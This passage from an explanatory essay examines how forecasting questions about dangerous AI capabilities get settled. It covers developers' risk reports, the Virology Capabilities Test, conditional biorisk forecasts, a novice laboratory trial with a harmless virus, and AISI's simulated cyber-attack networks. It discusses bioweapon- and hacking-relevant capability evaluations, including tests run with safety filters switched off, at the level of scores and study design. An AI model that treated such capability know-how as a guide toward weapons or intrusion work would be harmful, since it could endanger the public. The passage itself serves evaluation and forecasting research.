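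A developer can also report late in good faith. Anthropic told investors that it had not always recognised an acceleration at once and might miss one in future. Its reporting schedule adds further delay. FutureSearch notes that the company's policy requires a public risk report every three to six months. If an ability appears at a random time between reports, the average wait for the next report is half the interval, or six weeks to three months, unless a new model's release prompts an earlier announcement.

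Outside reviewers can sometimes show that a report is late. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, had access to Anthropic's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact confidential information from the review, but METR could disclose whether its findings depended on anything removed.

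A company can also base its verdict on little evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's conclusion that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. Most of the tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. They knew the work better than any outsider could, but they were judging their employer's product, and the finding might have changed if a few of them had answered differently.

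A company listing on the stock market has a reason to disclose known risks in its prospectus, because investors could sue if it left them out. But FutureSearch expects a newly listed company to be more careful about formal declarations. Anthropic could therefore describe a danger at length in a filing while avoiding the short, dated sentence about a named model that is needed to settle a forecasting question.

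### Traders who know before the announcement

OpenAI wrote on 7 August that it had reached its conclusion about Astra "last night", after several days of tests. During those days, the testers and executives knew something about the answer that no outsider did. Suppose a market had given a 5% chance that OpenAI would say by the end of the month that it "cannot rule out" Critical. An employee who knew the announcement was coming could have bought contracts at 5 cents each and collected a dollar on each the next day.

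An insider's trade would make the price more accurate, and outsiders who noticed the jump would learn the news early. But they would also lose money to the insider, and after a few such losses they might stop trading. The price would then mostly reflect whether anybody at the company was willing to leak.

An employee who helps write the announcement has a further advantage, because its wording can decide a bet. The company may legitimately choose between "treated as", "cannot rule out" and "meets", and any of them might honestly describe uncertain evidence. An insider has little to gain when only points or play money are at stake, and on a Metaculus page with one forecaster would mainly be giving away a company secret.

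## A virology test as a stand-in for bioweapons skill

When a forecasting question depends on a test score, nobody has to argue about whether "treated as" means "reached". The test's owner can run it on a new model and get a score without anyone handling a pathogen. The best-known example in biology is the Virology Capabilities Test. In 2025 it settled a forecasting question that most participants had expected to stay open until after 2030, although the result was much more informative about the test than about the danger.

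### What the questions cover

SecureBio built the test with the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Each of its 322 questions describes a virology laboratory experiment, often with an image, and the person or model taking the test must work out what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio explains in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* that it wanted to measure the practical knowledge researchers get from colleagues and from their own failures, because ordinary exam questions miss it.

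Researchers use all the methods in the test every day for beneficial work. SecureBio chose methods that could also help someone make a dangerous virus, and left out general cell biology and a small amount of material it considered too hazardous. These choices make the test safe to run, but they also make a high score evidence of a related skill, not of the ability to make a bioweapon.

Sixty-eight virologists, with an average of nearly six years of research experience, wrote more than 500 questions for the test based on their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web.

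To get a human score for comparison, SecureBio gave virologists questions from the areas they had named as their strongest. The virologists averaged 22.1%, even with internet access.

That seems very low for specialists working in their own field, but the marking is strict. As Epoch AI explains, each question in this format comes with a list of statements, and the test-taker has to select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Suppose that a question has five statements and an expert judges each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting the whole question right is:

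0.74⁵ = 0.22

Under the same invented assumptions, a model that judged each statement correctly 85% of the time would score 44%. So a model can double the experts' score without being twice as good at virology.

The answer key may also be partly responsible. It records what a few virologists agreed on, and SecureBio concluded that individual experts were worse than expected at identifying their field's consensus. Leading models were surprisingly good at it, perhaps because their training text contains the views of many specialists. In a few cases the models consistently disagreed with the key, and SecureBio began to wonder how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard.

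### From Gemini 1.5 Pro to GPT-5.5

The first model to beat the median virologist on the test was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, but its score was not published until April 2025. A forecasting question on when AI would pass that mark would therefore need to specify whether it meant the model's release or the publication of its score.

| Test-taker | Score | Share of experts outperformed |
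|---|---|---|
| Virologists in their own specialties | 22.1% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release version (April 2026) | 52.0% | 100% |

SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for eight days before its release, with OpenAI's filter on biological content switched off. GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to outperform every expert who had taken the test. Later models can still score higher, but they cannot improve on the share of experts outperformed, shown in the last column.

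GPT-5.5 did not refuse any of the virology questions, but refusals can greatly change other scores. On a related SecureBio test about especially worrying pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions and did better than GPT-5.5 on the ones it answered. Opus 4 scored below 10% if refusals count as wrong answers, and above 64.7% if they are left out. Anyone who writes a forecasting question about such a score has to decide in advance how to count refusals, and should also specify whether the developer's safeguards are on.

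### A forecast with a condition attached

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance of such an epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%.

The participants then estimated the same risk under thirteen hypothetical scenarios about what language models could do. In one, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test when tested in the first quarter of 2026. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%, and the superforecasters' answers were similar.

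A conditional forecast is a probability that assumes something else has happened. It is useful here because researchers would learn little about which number was better by waiting for 2028. If there is no epidemic that year, a forecast of 0.3% gets a Brier score of 0.000009 and a forecast of 1.5% gets 0.000225, both almost perfect. But researchers can check the test result straight away.

Most participants thought AI would not match the top team until after 2030. Because the scenario was associated with such a large increase in risk, the researchers then worked with SecureBio on what *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* calls a baselining study, which measures how well people do so that a model can be compared with them. They found that o3's score from April 2025 already matched that of a group of top-performing virologists.

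They could settle this condition easily because it required only two scores on the same test. Anyone could use o3, so the answer did not depend on what OpenAI chose to announce or how cautiously. No judge had to decide whether a virus would have worked. Another of the thirteen scenarios, in which AI did well on long written questions about creating biological threats, was harder to settle. The institute behind the study said only that a model had likely met that condition too.

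*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, refers to AI "matching" the top team in its text but to AI that will "outperform" it in a chart caption. An exact tie would satisfy only the first wording. The checking was also not fully independent, since SecureBio had made the test and Seth Donoughe, who works there, co-wrote the study.

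The institute took the early result as a sign that experts were underestimating AI. That is probably part of the explanation, but the forecasters also had to guess how well the top team would do. Someone who expected the best virologists to score 80% could reasonably have chosen a date in the 2030s. Since o3 matched the top team while getting fewer than half of the questions right, the team's score was probably modest, and some of the forecasting error may have come from overestimating the virologists.

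### Why the risk did not become 1.5%

It does not necessarily follow from the two findings that the risk is now 1.5%, even though the experts gave that figure for a world in which AI passed the test, and AI had passed it. TIME's *In the Loop* (2025) reported that recent developments "could mean" that human-caused pandemics were five times more likely than a year earlier, and five is 1.5 divided by 0.3.

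A hypothetical example shows the problem with this. Suppose a forecaster imagines 100 equally likely futures, and AI matches the top team by early 2026 in only four of them. In two of those four, AI is also good at helping people in a real laboratory, while in the other two it is good at little beyond answering written questions.

| Kind of future | Number out of 100 | Annual risk of an epidemic |
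|---|---|---|
| AI does not match the team | 96 | 0.25% |
| AI matches the team and helps in the laboratory | 2 | 2.75% |
| AI matches the team but helps only on paper | 2 | 0.25% |

Her overall estimate is the average across all 100 futures:

(96 × 0.25% + 2 × 2.75% + 2 × 0.25%) / 100 = 0.3%

Her conditional estimate is the average across the four in which AI matches the team:

(2 × 2.75% + 2 × 0.25%) / 4 = 1.5%

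These are the same two figures that the median expert gave. If she learned that AI had matched the team and learned nothing else, she should indeed move to 1.5%. But she would learn other things at the same time. She might find out that specialists average only 22.1%, that matching them took less than she had assumed, or that people with chatbots still struggle in the laboratory. Suppose this evidence leads her to think that the chance of real laboratory help is 10% instead of 50%. Then her estimate is:

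0.1 × 2.75% + 0.9 × 0.25% = 0.5%

Other evidence could move her estimate the other way. If she became 80% sure that AI helped in the laboratory, her estimate would be 2.25%. Almost all of the difference comes from how likely she thinks it is that AI helps there, and the test result is only partial evidence of that.

The two published figures also imply that anyone who held both of them thought an early pass was unlikely. The chance of an epidemic can't be smaller than the chance of an epidemic that follows a pass, so:

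P(pass) × 1.5% ≤ 0.3%, so P(pass) ≤ 20%

This applies to a single forecaster, and the study's figures are group medians, so it is only a rough guide to what the participants believed. But someone who sees an event they thought unlikely should ask whether they were wrong about AI or about how hard the test was. The 1.5% was a forecast for a scenario that the participants did not expect.

Forecasters also had to make assumptions about safeguards. In another of the study's scenarios, AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, and the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if developers kept their models closed and hard to trick into misbehaving, and companies that sell synthetic DNA had to check their customers and orders. Since then some developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, have added protections. Others have released powerful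 models that anyone can download and modify, including the one in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A forecaster who had assumed that all developers would protect their models, or that none would, would also need to revise the conditional estimate.

A conditional forecast doesn't imply that passing the test causes the danger. A developer could train a model on thousands of similar questions and raise its score without making it any more useful to a terrorist.

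After o3 had passed the test, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to estimate the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028. They answered before they knew the results of a laboratory trial with novices, and their median was 0.3%, the same as the original baseline. The new survey's definition was slightly broader because it also counted an outbreak that did $1 trillion of damage, which should have raised the estimate if anything.

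This doesn't prove that the first group's conditional forecast was wrong. The respondents were different people, and some may not have known about o3's result. Their estimates also varied so much that the choice of participants could easily matter more than the test result. A quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at least 200 times higher, at 1% or more.

### Saturation, secrecy and missing hands

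Epoch AI reviewed the biology tests of eight AI developers in June 2025 and concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons.

One problem was saturation, which happens when models get nearly everything on a test right, so their scores no longer show which model is better. On most public biology benchmarks (standard sets of questions that testers can mark automatically), models scored below expert level in early 2023 and were approaching perfect scores two years later. These benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

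Epoch AI rated the Virology Capabilities Test well above two other common benchmarks. In one of the others, models must find artificial errors added to published laboratory protocols, even though a real attacker could look up the correct version. The other is more like a science quiz. Anthropic had described the virology test as saturated because its model beat the experts, but Epoch AI thought this was a mistake because the top score was 43.8%. Forecasters could easily make the same mistake, which would matter because a question about beating experts and one about nearly perfect scores might resolve years apart.

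Like Planned Obsolescence, Epoch AI finds a low score reassuring and a high one ambiguous, and the virologists' own results illustrate why. A specialist who scores 22% can grow a virus, while a model that scores 52% cannot handle lab equipment, so the test measures only part of what lets the specialist do the work.

Private evaluations might measure more, but outsiders often can't tell what the results mean. In Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4, the group with only the internet scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement, which the company treated as a sign of significant risk, would have meant a score of 125%. Epoch AI pointed out that nobody could reach this if the scale stopped at 100%, and Anthropic had not published the scale. Disclosing the maximum score probably wouldn't help an attacker. Four of the eight developers, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had not published any results, so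 a forecasting question about "any AI model" would in practice cover only the few companies that report.

Making a virus also takes practical skill at the bench and a laboratory that is expensive and hard to assemble without attracting attention, and written tests measure neither. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), published before the virology test, found that much of the research in this area was speculative or had weak or unclear methods. It argued that determining whether AI increases the danger requires both a sound account of how an attack would happen and a reliable way to test that account. The virology test addressed part of the criticism about method but did not test a whole route to an attack.

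Epoch AI did not think the need for manual skill and a laboratory was a decisive objection. Virologists do not seem to regard manual skill as much more important than the other obstacles, and many people already have access to a laboratory. Epoch AI therefore thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating its precautions for Claude Opus 4, since the evidence was too weak to show whether the model was dangerous or safe.

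### The case for taking the scores seriously

*AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a commentary by people involved in the testing, calls the virology score a "reasonable proxy" for useful ability. It argues that only a few hundred virologists have trained in top programmes and none has wanted to start a pandemic, but that if chatbots give the same skills to hundreds of millions of people, a few of them might. It concludes that the risk rises by orders of magnitude. This follows only if getting expert advice is much the same as having an expert's skills, which the critics deny. The commentary also concedes that no freely available chatbot could make and release a lethal virus for a user with no expertise.

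SecureBio has a better answer to the common objection that a novice would not know enough to ask such detailed questions. Manuals, tutorials and the chatbots themselves can get a beginner to the point where an experiment fails. The test covers the problems after that point that virologists think people are most likely to get stuck on without experienced help.

Some evidence also suggests that novices can use what the models know. Scale Labs, a research group at the AI company Scale, worked with SecureBio and university researchers on a study in which non-experts attempted biosecurity tasks on a computer. Those with AI consistently beat those who could only search the internet, and on several benchmarks they also beat trained experts. The study did not test whether they could do the work in a laboratory. Anthropic similarly notes that its models outperform specialists in the specialists' own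 fields, so the result does not just reflect broad general knowledge, but it also wants evaluations that involve real people and closely resemble the threat.

The most detailed attempt to get from abilities to danger comes from GovAI, a research organisation that studies the governance of AI. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers one threat, an individual or very small group that engineers a virus and causes an epidemic. His model divides the danger into six quantities:

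- how many people there are of each type, such as biologists with doctorates or science graduates
- what share of them could make the virus in a laboratory
- how many would get past the remaining obstacles, including the police
- how many would try in a given year
- how likely an attack would be to grow into an epidemic
- how many people the epidemic would kill

He then changes the quantities that AI might affect. For people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, he raises the share who could make a virus from about 1% to 11%, and the yearly chance that one of them tries from about 0.03 to 0.06 in a million. He keeps the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic at 20% and the central estimate of deaths at 2.5 million. Without further safeguards, the annual probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%.

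The uncertainty is large. Righetti's 90% range is 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI abilities and 0.15% to 13% with them, so the two ranges overlap considerably. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%, close to his own. The reviewers had read his analysis first, however, so their agreement adds less than separate estimates would. Righetti also co-wrote the July 2025 study, so the two projects' similar results are not independent either.

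Breaking the risk into parts makes it easier to see where people disagree. A sceptic who thinks laboratory skill is the main obstacle can lower the 11% and keep the other estimates, while one who thinks terrorists rarely choose biology can lower the estimate of how many try. If each gave only a single conditional forecast, readers would see two lower numbers but not the reasons for them.

But the model doesn't include scores on the Virology Capabilities Test. Righetti's AI scenario begins when a randomised trial finds that AI enables an additional 10% of science graduates to make influenza viruses, and a panel of experts also judges AI-assisted attack plans to be satisfactory. To use o3's score of 43.8% or GPT-5.5's 52.0%, someone would first have to find out how many more people can do the laboratory work with that AI's help.

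## A laboratory trial with a harmless virus

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried to measure that help. It gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks in a working laboratory and let half of them use language models. It counted how many in each group could carry out the main steps of making a harmless virus that researchers use in gene therapy.

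The trial's design resembles the experiment that Planned Obsolescence had called the most convincing its author could think of, except that participants did not have to make a virus from start to finish. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the trial as the largest public one of its kind. One co-author is Righetti, whose model of bioterrorism starts from the result of such a trial.

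### Eight weeks without a teacher

Most of the participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the developers' safety filters. They blocked email and messaging for both groups so nobody could ask a friend for help.

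The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and using cells to produce the virus. Participants also did a warm-up exercise in measuring small volumes of liquid and a final task in measuring RNA. Staff told them what each task should produce but not how to do it. They had to find a method, work out the equipment, and choose materials from a list that included useless ones. They could try as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions.

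Before the trial began, the researchers publicly registered their main measure, the share of people who completed all three core tasks. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from. Both precautions make the trial better evidence for settling a forecast, because nobody could pick a convenient measure afterwards or mark one group more generously.

After the last session, but before learning who was in which group, the researchers lowered the pass mark to a fifth of the original amount of virus, because they had supplied too little DNA for the original mark to be realistic. The reason seems sound, but a forecasting question that had copied the original pass mark would no longer have matched the published result.

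### Five successes against four

Five of the 76 people with only the internet (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, as did four of the 77 with language models (5.2%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The results for single tasks, from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, look better for the models.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
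|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

It may seem odd that the models group did better on two of the three core tasks but worse on all three together. If success at one task had nothing to do with success at another, the chance of completing all three would be the product of the separate rates:

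Internet only: 0.55 × 0.18 × 0.12 = 1.2%

With models: 0.69 × 0.16 × 0.18 = 2.0%

That would mean about one success in the first group and one or two in the second. The real numbers were higher because the tasks were connected. Nobody could try to produce the virus without first keeping cells alive, and people who were good at one task were probably good at others. The main result therefore depended on which group a few unusually capable people were randomly assigned to. With two more successes, the models group would have been ahead.

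### What nine successes can rule out

People with models succeeded about four-fifths as often as people without them (5.2% against 6.6%, a ratio of 0.79). The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Models might therefore have cut the success rate to about a quarter of what it would have been, or raised it to more than two and a half times that level.

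A trial this size could easily miss a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculated that they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success from using models, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but novices found the work much harder than expected. A similar calculation suggests that reliably detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 350 people in each group.

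The trial is better at ruling out a very large effect. A standard calculation from the nine successes puts the true difference between 10 percentage points worse and 7 points better with models. Righetti's AI scenario required a gain of 10 points among science graduates trying to make influenza, a harder virus to make. Most participants here were still students, so the comparison is rough, but models from mid-2025 probably did not help that much.

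The researchers later pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that language models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. (The earlier range has the same upper end by coincidence.) For the three core tasks together, the pooled estimate was 1.32, although the raw ratio was 0.79. The pooled estimate is higher because the method assumes that the tasks have something in common, so the good results with cells raise the estimates for the other tasks.

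That assumption is reasonable, but the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, which makes it weaker evidence than the measure they had registered. The choice of analysis can also change how a forecast is settled. If a question asks whether models improved novices' chances of completing the core tasks, the raw counts suggest NO. The pooled estimate suggests YES if the rules require only "more likely than not", but leaves the question open if they require 95% confidence.

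### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people about an outbreak in 2028: 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Before they knew the trial's results, they also predicted what share of each group in the trial would complete all three core tasks.

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
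| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. For the models group, the overall median implies that 21 people would succeed, but only four did. The superforecasters' forecast of 16% was also too high, since it implies 12 successes. If each person had had a 16% chance, the probability of four or fewer successes would have been about 0.4%, so bad luck is a poor explanation for the superforecasters' error. Their forecast for the internet group was close, implying six successes when there were five.

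The evidence that general forecasting skill beats knowledge of virology is thin. Only 17 virologists made forecasts, and the institute's direct tests found no statistically significant differences between the groups. When it repeatedly drew random samples from its respondents, the groups ranked in the same order in more than 75% of the samples, which is suggestive but leaves considerable room for chance. Everyone was also predicting a single trial, so one surprise about how hard the tasks were could have made a whole group's forecasts less accurate.

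The ranking may also depend on which quantity is scored. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates, but their two medians imply that models would make success only 1.33 times as likely, almost the same as the researchers' pooled estimate of 1.32. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The ratio of two medians is a crude measure of a group's opinion, but the virologists may have overestimated beginners while being fairly realistic about how much chatbots would help them.

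Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, this time knowing the trial's result. Their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. They had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so the trial may not account for the whole change.

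The forecasters lowered their estimate of the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point after such a large surprise. They did not think laboratory skill was the only thing that mattered. Their median estimate rose only to 0.7% when the institute asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with models and 5% without. It was 1.3% for a trial in which half of the participants succeeded.

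### Forecasts waiting for a repeat

The respondents also predicted the results of repeating the trial with newer models. Their median forecast for the models group was 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. These forecasts can be scored only if the repeats take place. Active Site says it is committed to repeating the work, but no repeat appears to have been published by early November 2026.

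A repeat may still have taken place. The first trial ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026. With the same delay, the results of a trial run in the summer of 2026 would come out in early 2027. Anyone writing a question about "a repeat in 2026" therefore has to specify whether the laboratory work or the publication must fall in that year.

METR (2026) published a co-author's proposal to run such trials about twice a year. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. The co-author thought finding people who could run such trials would be harder than finding the money.

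A repeat of the same size would be a weak test of the forecasts. A 7% success rate would be about five people out of 77, and 11% would be eight or nine. If the true chance were 7%, anything from one to ten successes would be unsurprising. One trial could show that the forecasters were badly wrong, as the first did, but not whether 7% was a better forecast than 11%.

There is some reason to think newer models would do better. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) describes what SecureBio and RAND researchers found when they read the participants' chatbot conversations and laboratory notebooks. The researchers concentrated on the choice of DNA pieces, a step people can do entirely at a computer.

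In the models group, 60 people ordered materials and 12 of them assembled the DNA correctly. Their notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination of pieces in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, of whom 12 (41%) did. The original data had suggested that most failed because of poor laboratory skills, since 56 of the 60 were recorded as having ordered the right materials, but many had also ordered wrong pieces.

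The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. If 41% of all 60 people had succeeded, the total would have been about 25 instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who found the right pieces despite bad advice may have been more careful in the laboratory too. It also covers only one of the three core tasks.

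The reanalysis would have changed the answer to a forecasting question about how many people chose the right materials. The count fell from 56 to 33 more than eight months after the paper appeared, although the participants and their notebooks were the same. A platform that had already settled the question would have had to decide whether to reopen it.

### The same question at a computer

The computer-based study by Scale Labs and SecureBio, reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), had a much more alarming result. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95% range of 2.63 to 6.87. Even the bottom of that range is slightly above the top of the range for Active Site's core tasks.

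The study covered eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours of work. Ten people without a science background did many written tasks over two months, alternating between working with the models and without them. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, usually did one long task each, either with models or without. Four of the tests had expert scores for comparison, and on three of them novices with models outscored experts who had only the internet.

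*Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post written with AI assistance, gives the accuracy behind the fourfold figure as about 5% without models and 17% with them. If those figures are right, the novices with models were still usually wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that the novices with models scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 22% for the specialists.

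The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were failing to get or recognise the best answers. Something similar may have happened in the laboratory. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". An expert might have noticed the mistake, but a beginner could waste days on it.

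Someone who asks "Do language models help novices with biology?" can therefore get several defensible answers.

| What the question measures | Without models | With models | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | No significant help |
| Keeping cells alive, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% | Not quite significant |
| Keeping cells alive, regular attenders | 62.5% | 79.7% | Significant help |
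| Typical laboratory task, pooled estimate | | 1.42 times as likely | Probably some help |
| Problems at a computer | | 4.16 times as accurate | Large help |

The two rows about cells come from the same task in the same trial. For all participants, the probability of seeing such a large advantage by chance was 5.9%, just above the usual 5% cut-off. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, it was 2.5%. The outcome of a bet could therefore depend on the choice of statistical method, as with OpenAI's 2024 study of written attack plans.

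The laboratory trial is the better source for a question about making a weapon, because a weapon-maker would have to do the physical work. The computer study is better evidence about the quality of the advice. If a question names neither study, the judge can answer either "no" or "four times" and cite a credible source for it.

### What a harmless virus leaves out

The virus in the trial cannot reproduce without help, and it is generally easier to make than influenza. The participants did not make even this virus from scratch, because the researchers kept the tasks separate for safety. The DNA that someone assembled in one task did not go into the virus in another. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and the materials. An attacker would have to obtain both without being noticed, complete every step and then spread the result.

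These omissions made success easier in the trial than in a real attempt, but other conditions made it harder. Participants had 156 hours in total, could not study at home and could not ask anyone for advice. A determined attacker might spend a year learning to use the models well. In the trial, 40% of the models group never uploaded a photograph to ask what had gone wrong, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. METR says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI outside them.

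The trial also studied beginners, so it provides little evidence about whether AI could help a team of trained scientists design a new weapon, the danger described by Anthropic's CB-2 threshold. METR expects trials with experts to be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

A result of "no significant uplift" doesn't rule out danger, because the danger also depends on how many people can succeed at all. About one in 15 novices completed all three core tasks using only the internet. Planned Obsolescence had left open whether a 5% success rate would be alarming. Both groups in the trial had roughly that rate, but the results don't show whether it is alarming.

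SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that beginners' lack of skill should not reassure us, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory techniques. The trial gives their argument some support, since more than half of the internet-only group learned to keep human cells alive, a skill people traditionally learn from a teacher. The low scores on the other two core tasks are evidence against it, at least for people with only eight weeks to learn.

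For settling a forecast, a trial with a harmless substitute has a large advantage over a company's rating because it produces a number under rules written in advance. But that number still has to be published. An advisory board assessed the risks of publishing Active Site's results before authorising publication, and two of the funders were represented on the board, including the Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's own body. There is no sign that anybody tried to suppress the findings, but a trial in which half of the novices succeeded would have been much harder to clear for publication. If a question is void when no study appears, its price will again be too low.

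The specialists who could interpret such a trial may also have worked on it. Of the two referees named in Manifold's pandemic-agents market, Jasper Goetting sat on the committee that decided which participants in this trial counted as regular attenders, and Jeff Kaufman was on the biosafety committee. They would be well informed about the trial, but a trader who wanted an outsider's opinion would have to ask someone else.

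## Cyber attack and long autonomous tasks: simulated tests and their limits

Active Site had to work with a harmless virus, since a perfect copy of a dangerous one is just as dangerous. Testers of cyber ability can lawfully get much closer to the real thing. They can build their own isolated network with the same software and weaknesses as a real company's. They can also reset the network and repeat the attack, which gives forecasters a success rate.

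### A network built for attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

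In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 successes in 10 attempts for a newer version of Mythos Preview and 3 in 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Ten attempts is a small number, and if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still get at least six of their nine combined successes about 18% of the time. Results on AISI's other network, "Cooling Tower", which includes the kind of system that controls industrial equipment, were better evidence of progress. No model had completed it before, and the newer version of Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

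A forecasting question about these results needs to specify the model version, the number of attempts and the budget for each attempt. The two versions of Mythos Preview have the same name, so "Will Mythos Preview succeed in at least half of its attempts?" has two answers. The answer to "Will any model complete the attack?" depends on how many times the testers try, because a model with a 10% chance per attempt has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and expected models to do better with more.

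A failed test can also mislead. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of Cooling Tower, so its failure gave almost no evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

The simulated networks leave out some things that make real attacks hard. They have no staff watching for intruders and lack many common security tools, and the model starts with access to the network. It is also not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once somebody had given it access, and could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

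The missing alarms could make a large difference. An attacker with a 30% chance per attempt and five free attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Now suppose that each failure has a 50% chance of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good. Even with unlimited attempts, the chance of ever succeeding is:

0.3 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.5) = 46%

The 50% is invented, and the simulation provides no way to estimate the real figure.

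### A score that companies were expected to hide

Forecasters had already underestimated progress on Cybench, a simpler test of hacking skill. Its tasks come from professional hacking competitions, in which players look for weaknesses in computer programs. The best score was 35% at the time of the late-2024 survey that AI Digest helped run. The median respondent predicted that it would reach 62% by the end of 2025, but it reached 82%. Respondents' forecasts were less accurate on this question than on the survey's other four about test scores.

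Epoch AI read the respondents' few dozen written explanations and found two likely reasons. Some respondents thought the tasks were hard and did not extrapolate from the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to withhold high scores, because those scores would suggest that a model was good at attacking computers and bring more scrutiny.

Someone who expected secrecy could have been right about the models. Suppose a forecaster thought that the best model would reach 80%, but saw a 40% chance that companies would publish no improvement at all, leaving the best known score at 35%. The average published score would then be:

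0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 35% = 62%

These inputs are invented, but they show that a forecast of 62% can come from someone who expected almost exactly the progress that took place, or from someone who expected much less progress and no secrecy. Finding out which mistake forecasters made requires asking them separately about the ability and the chance of publication.

The question also had to specify which Cybench score to use. Testers can guide a model through each task in smaller steps or leave it to do the whole task alone. The survey used the harder, unguided version.

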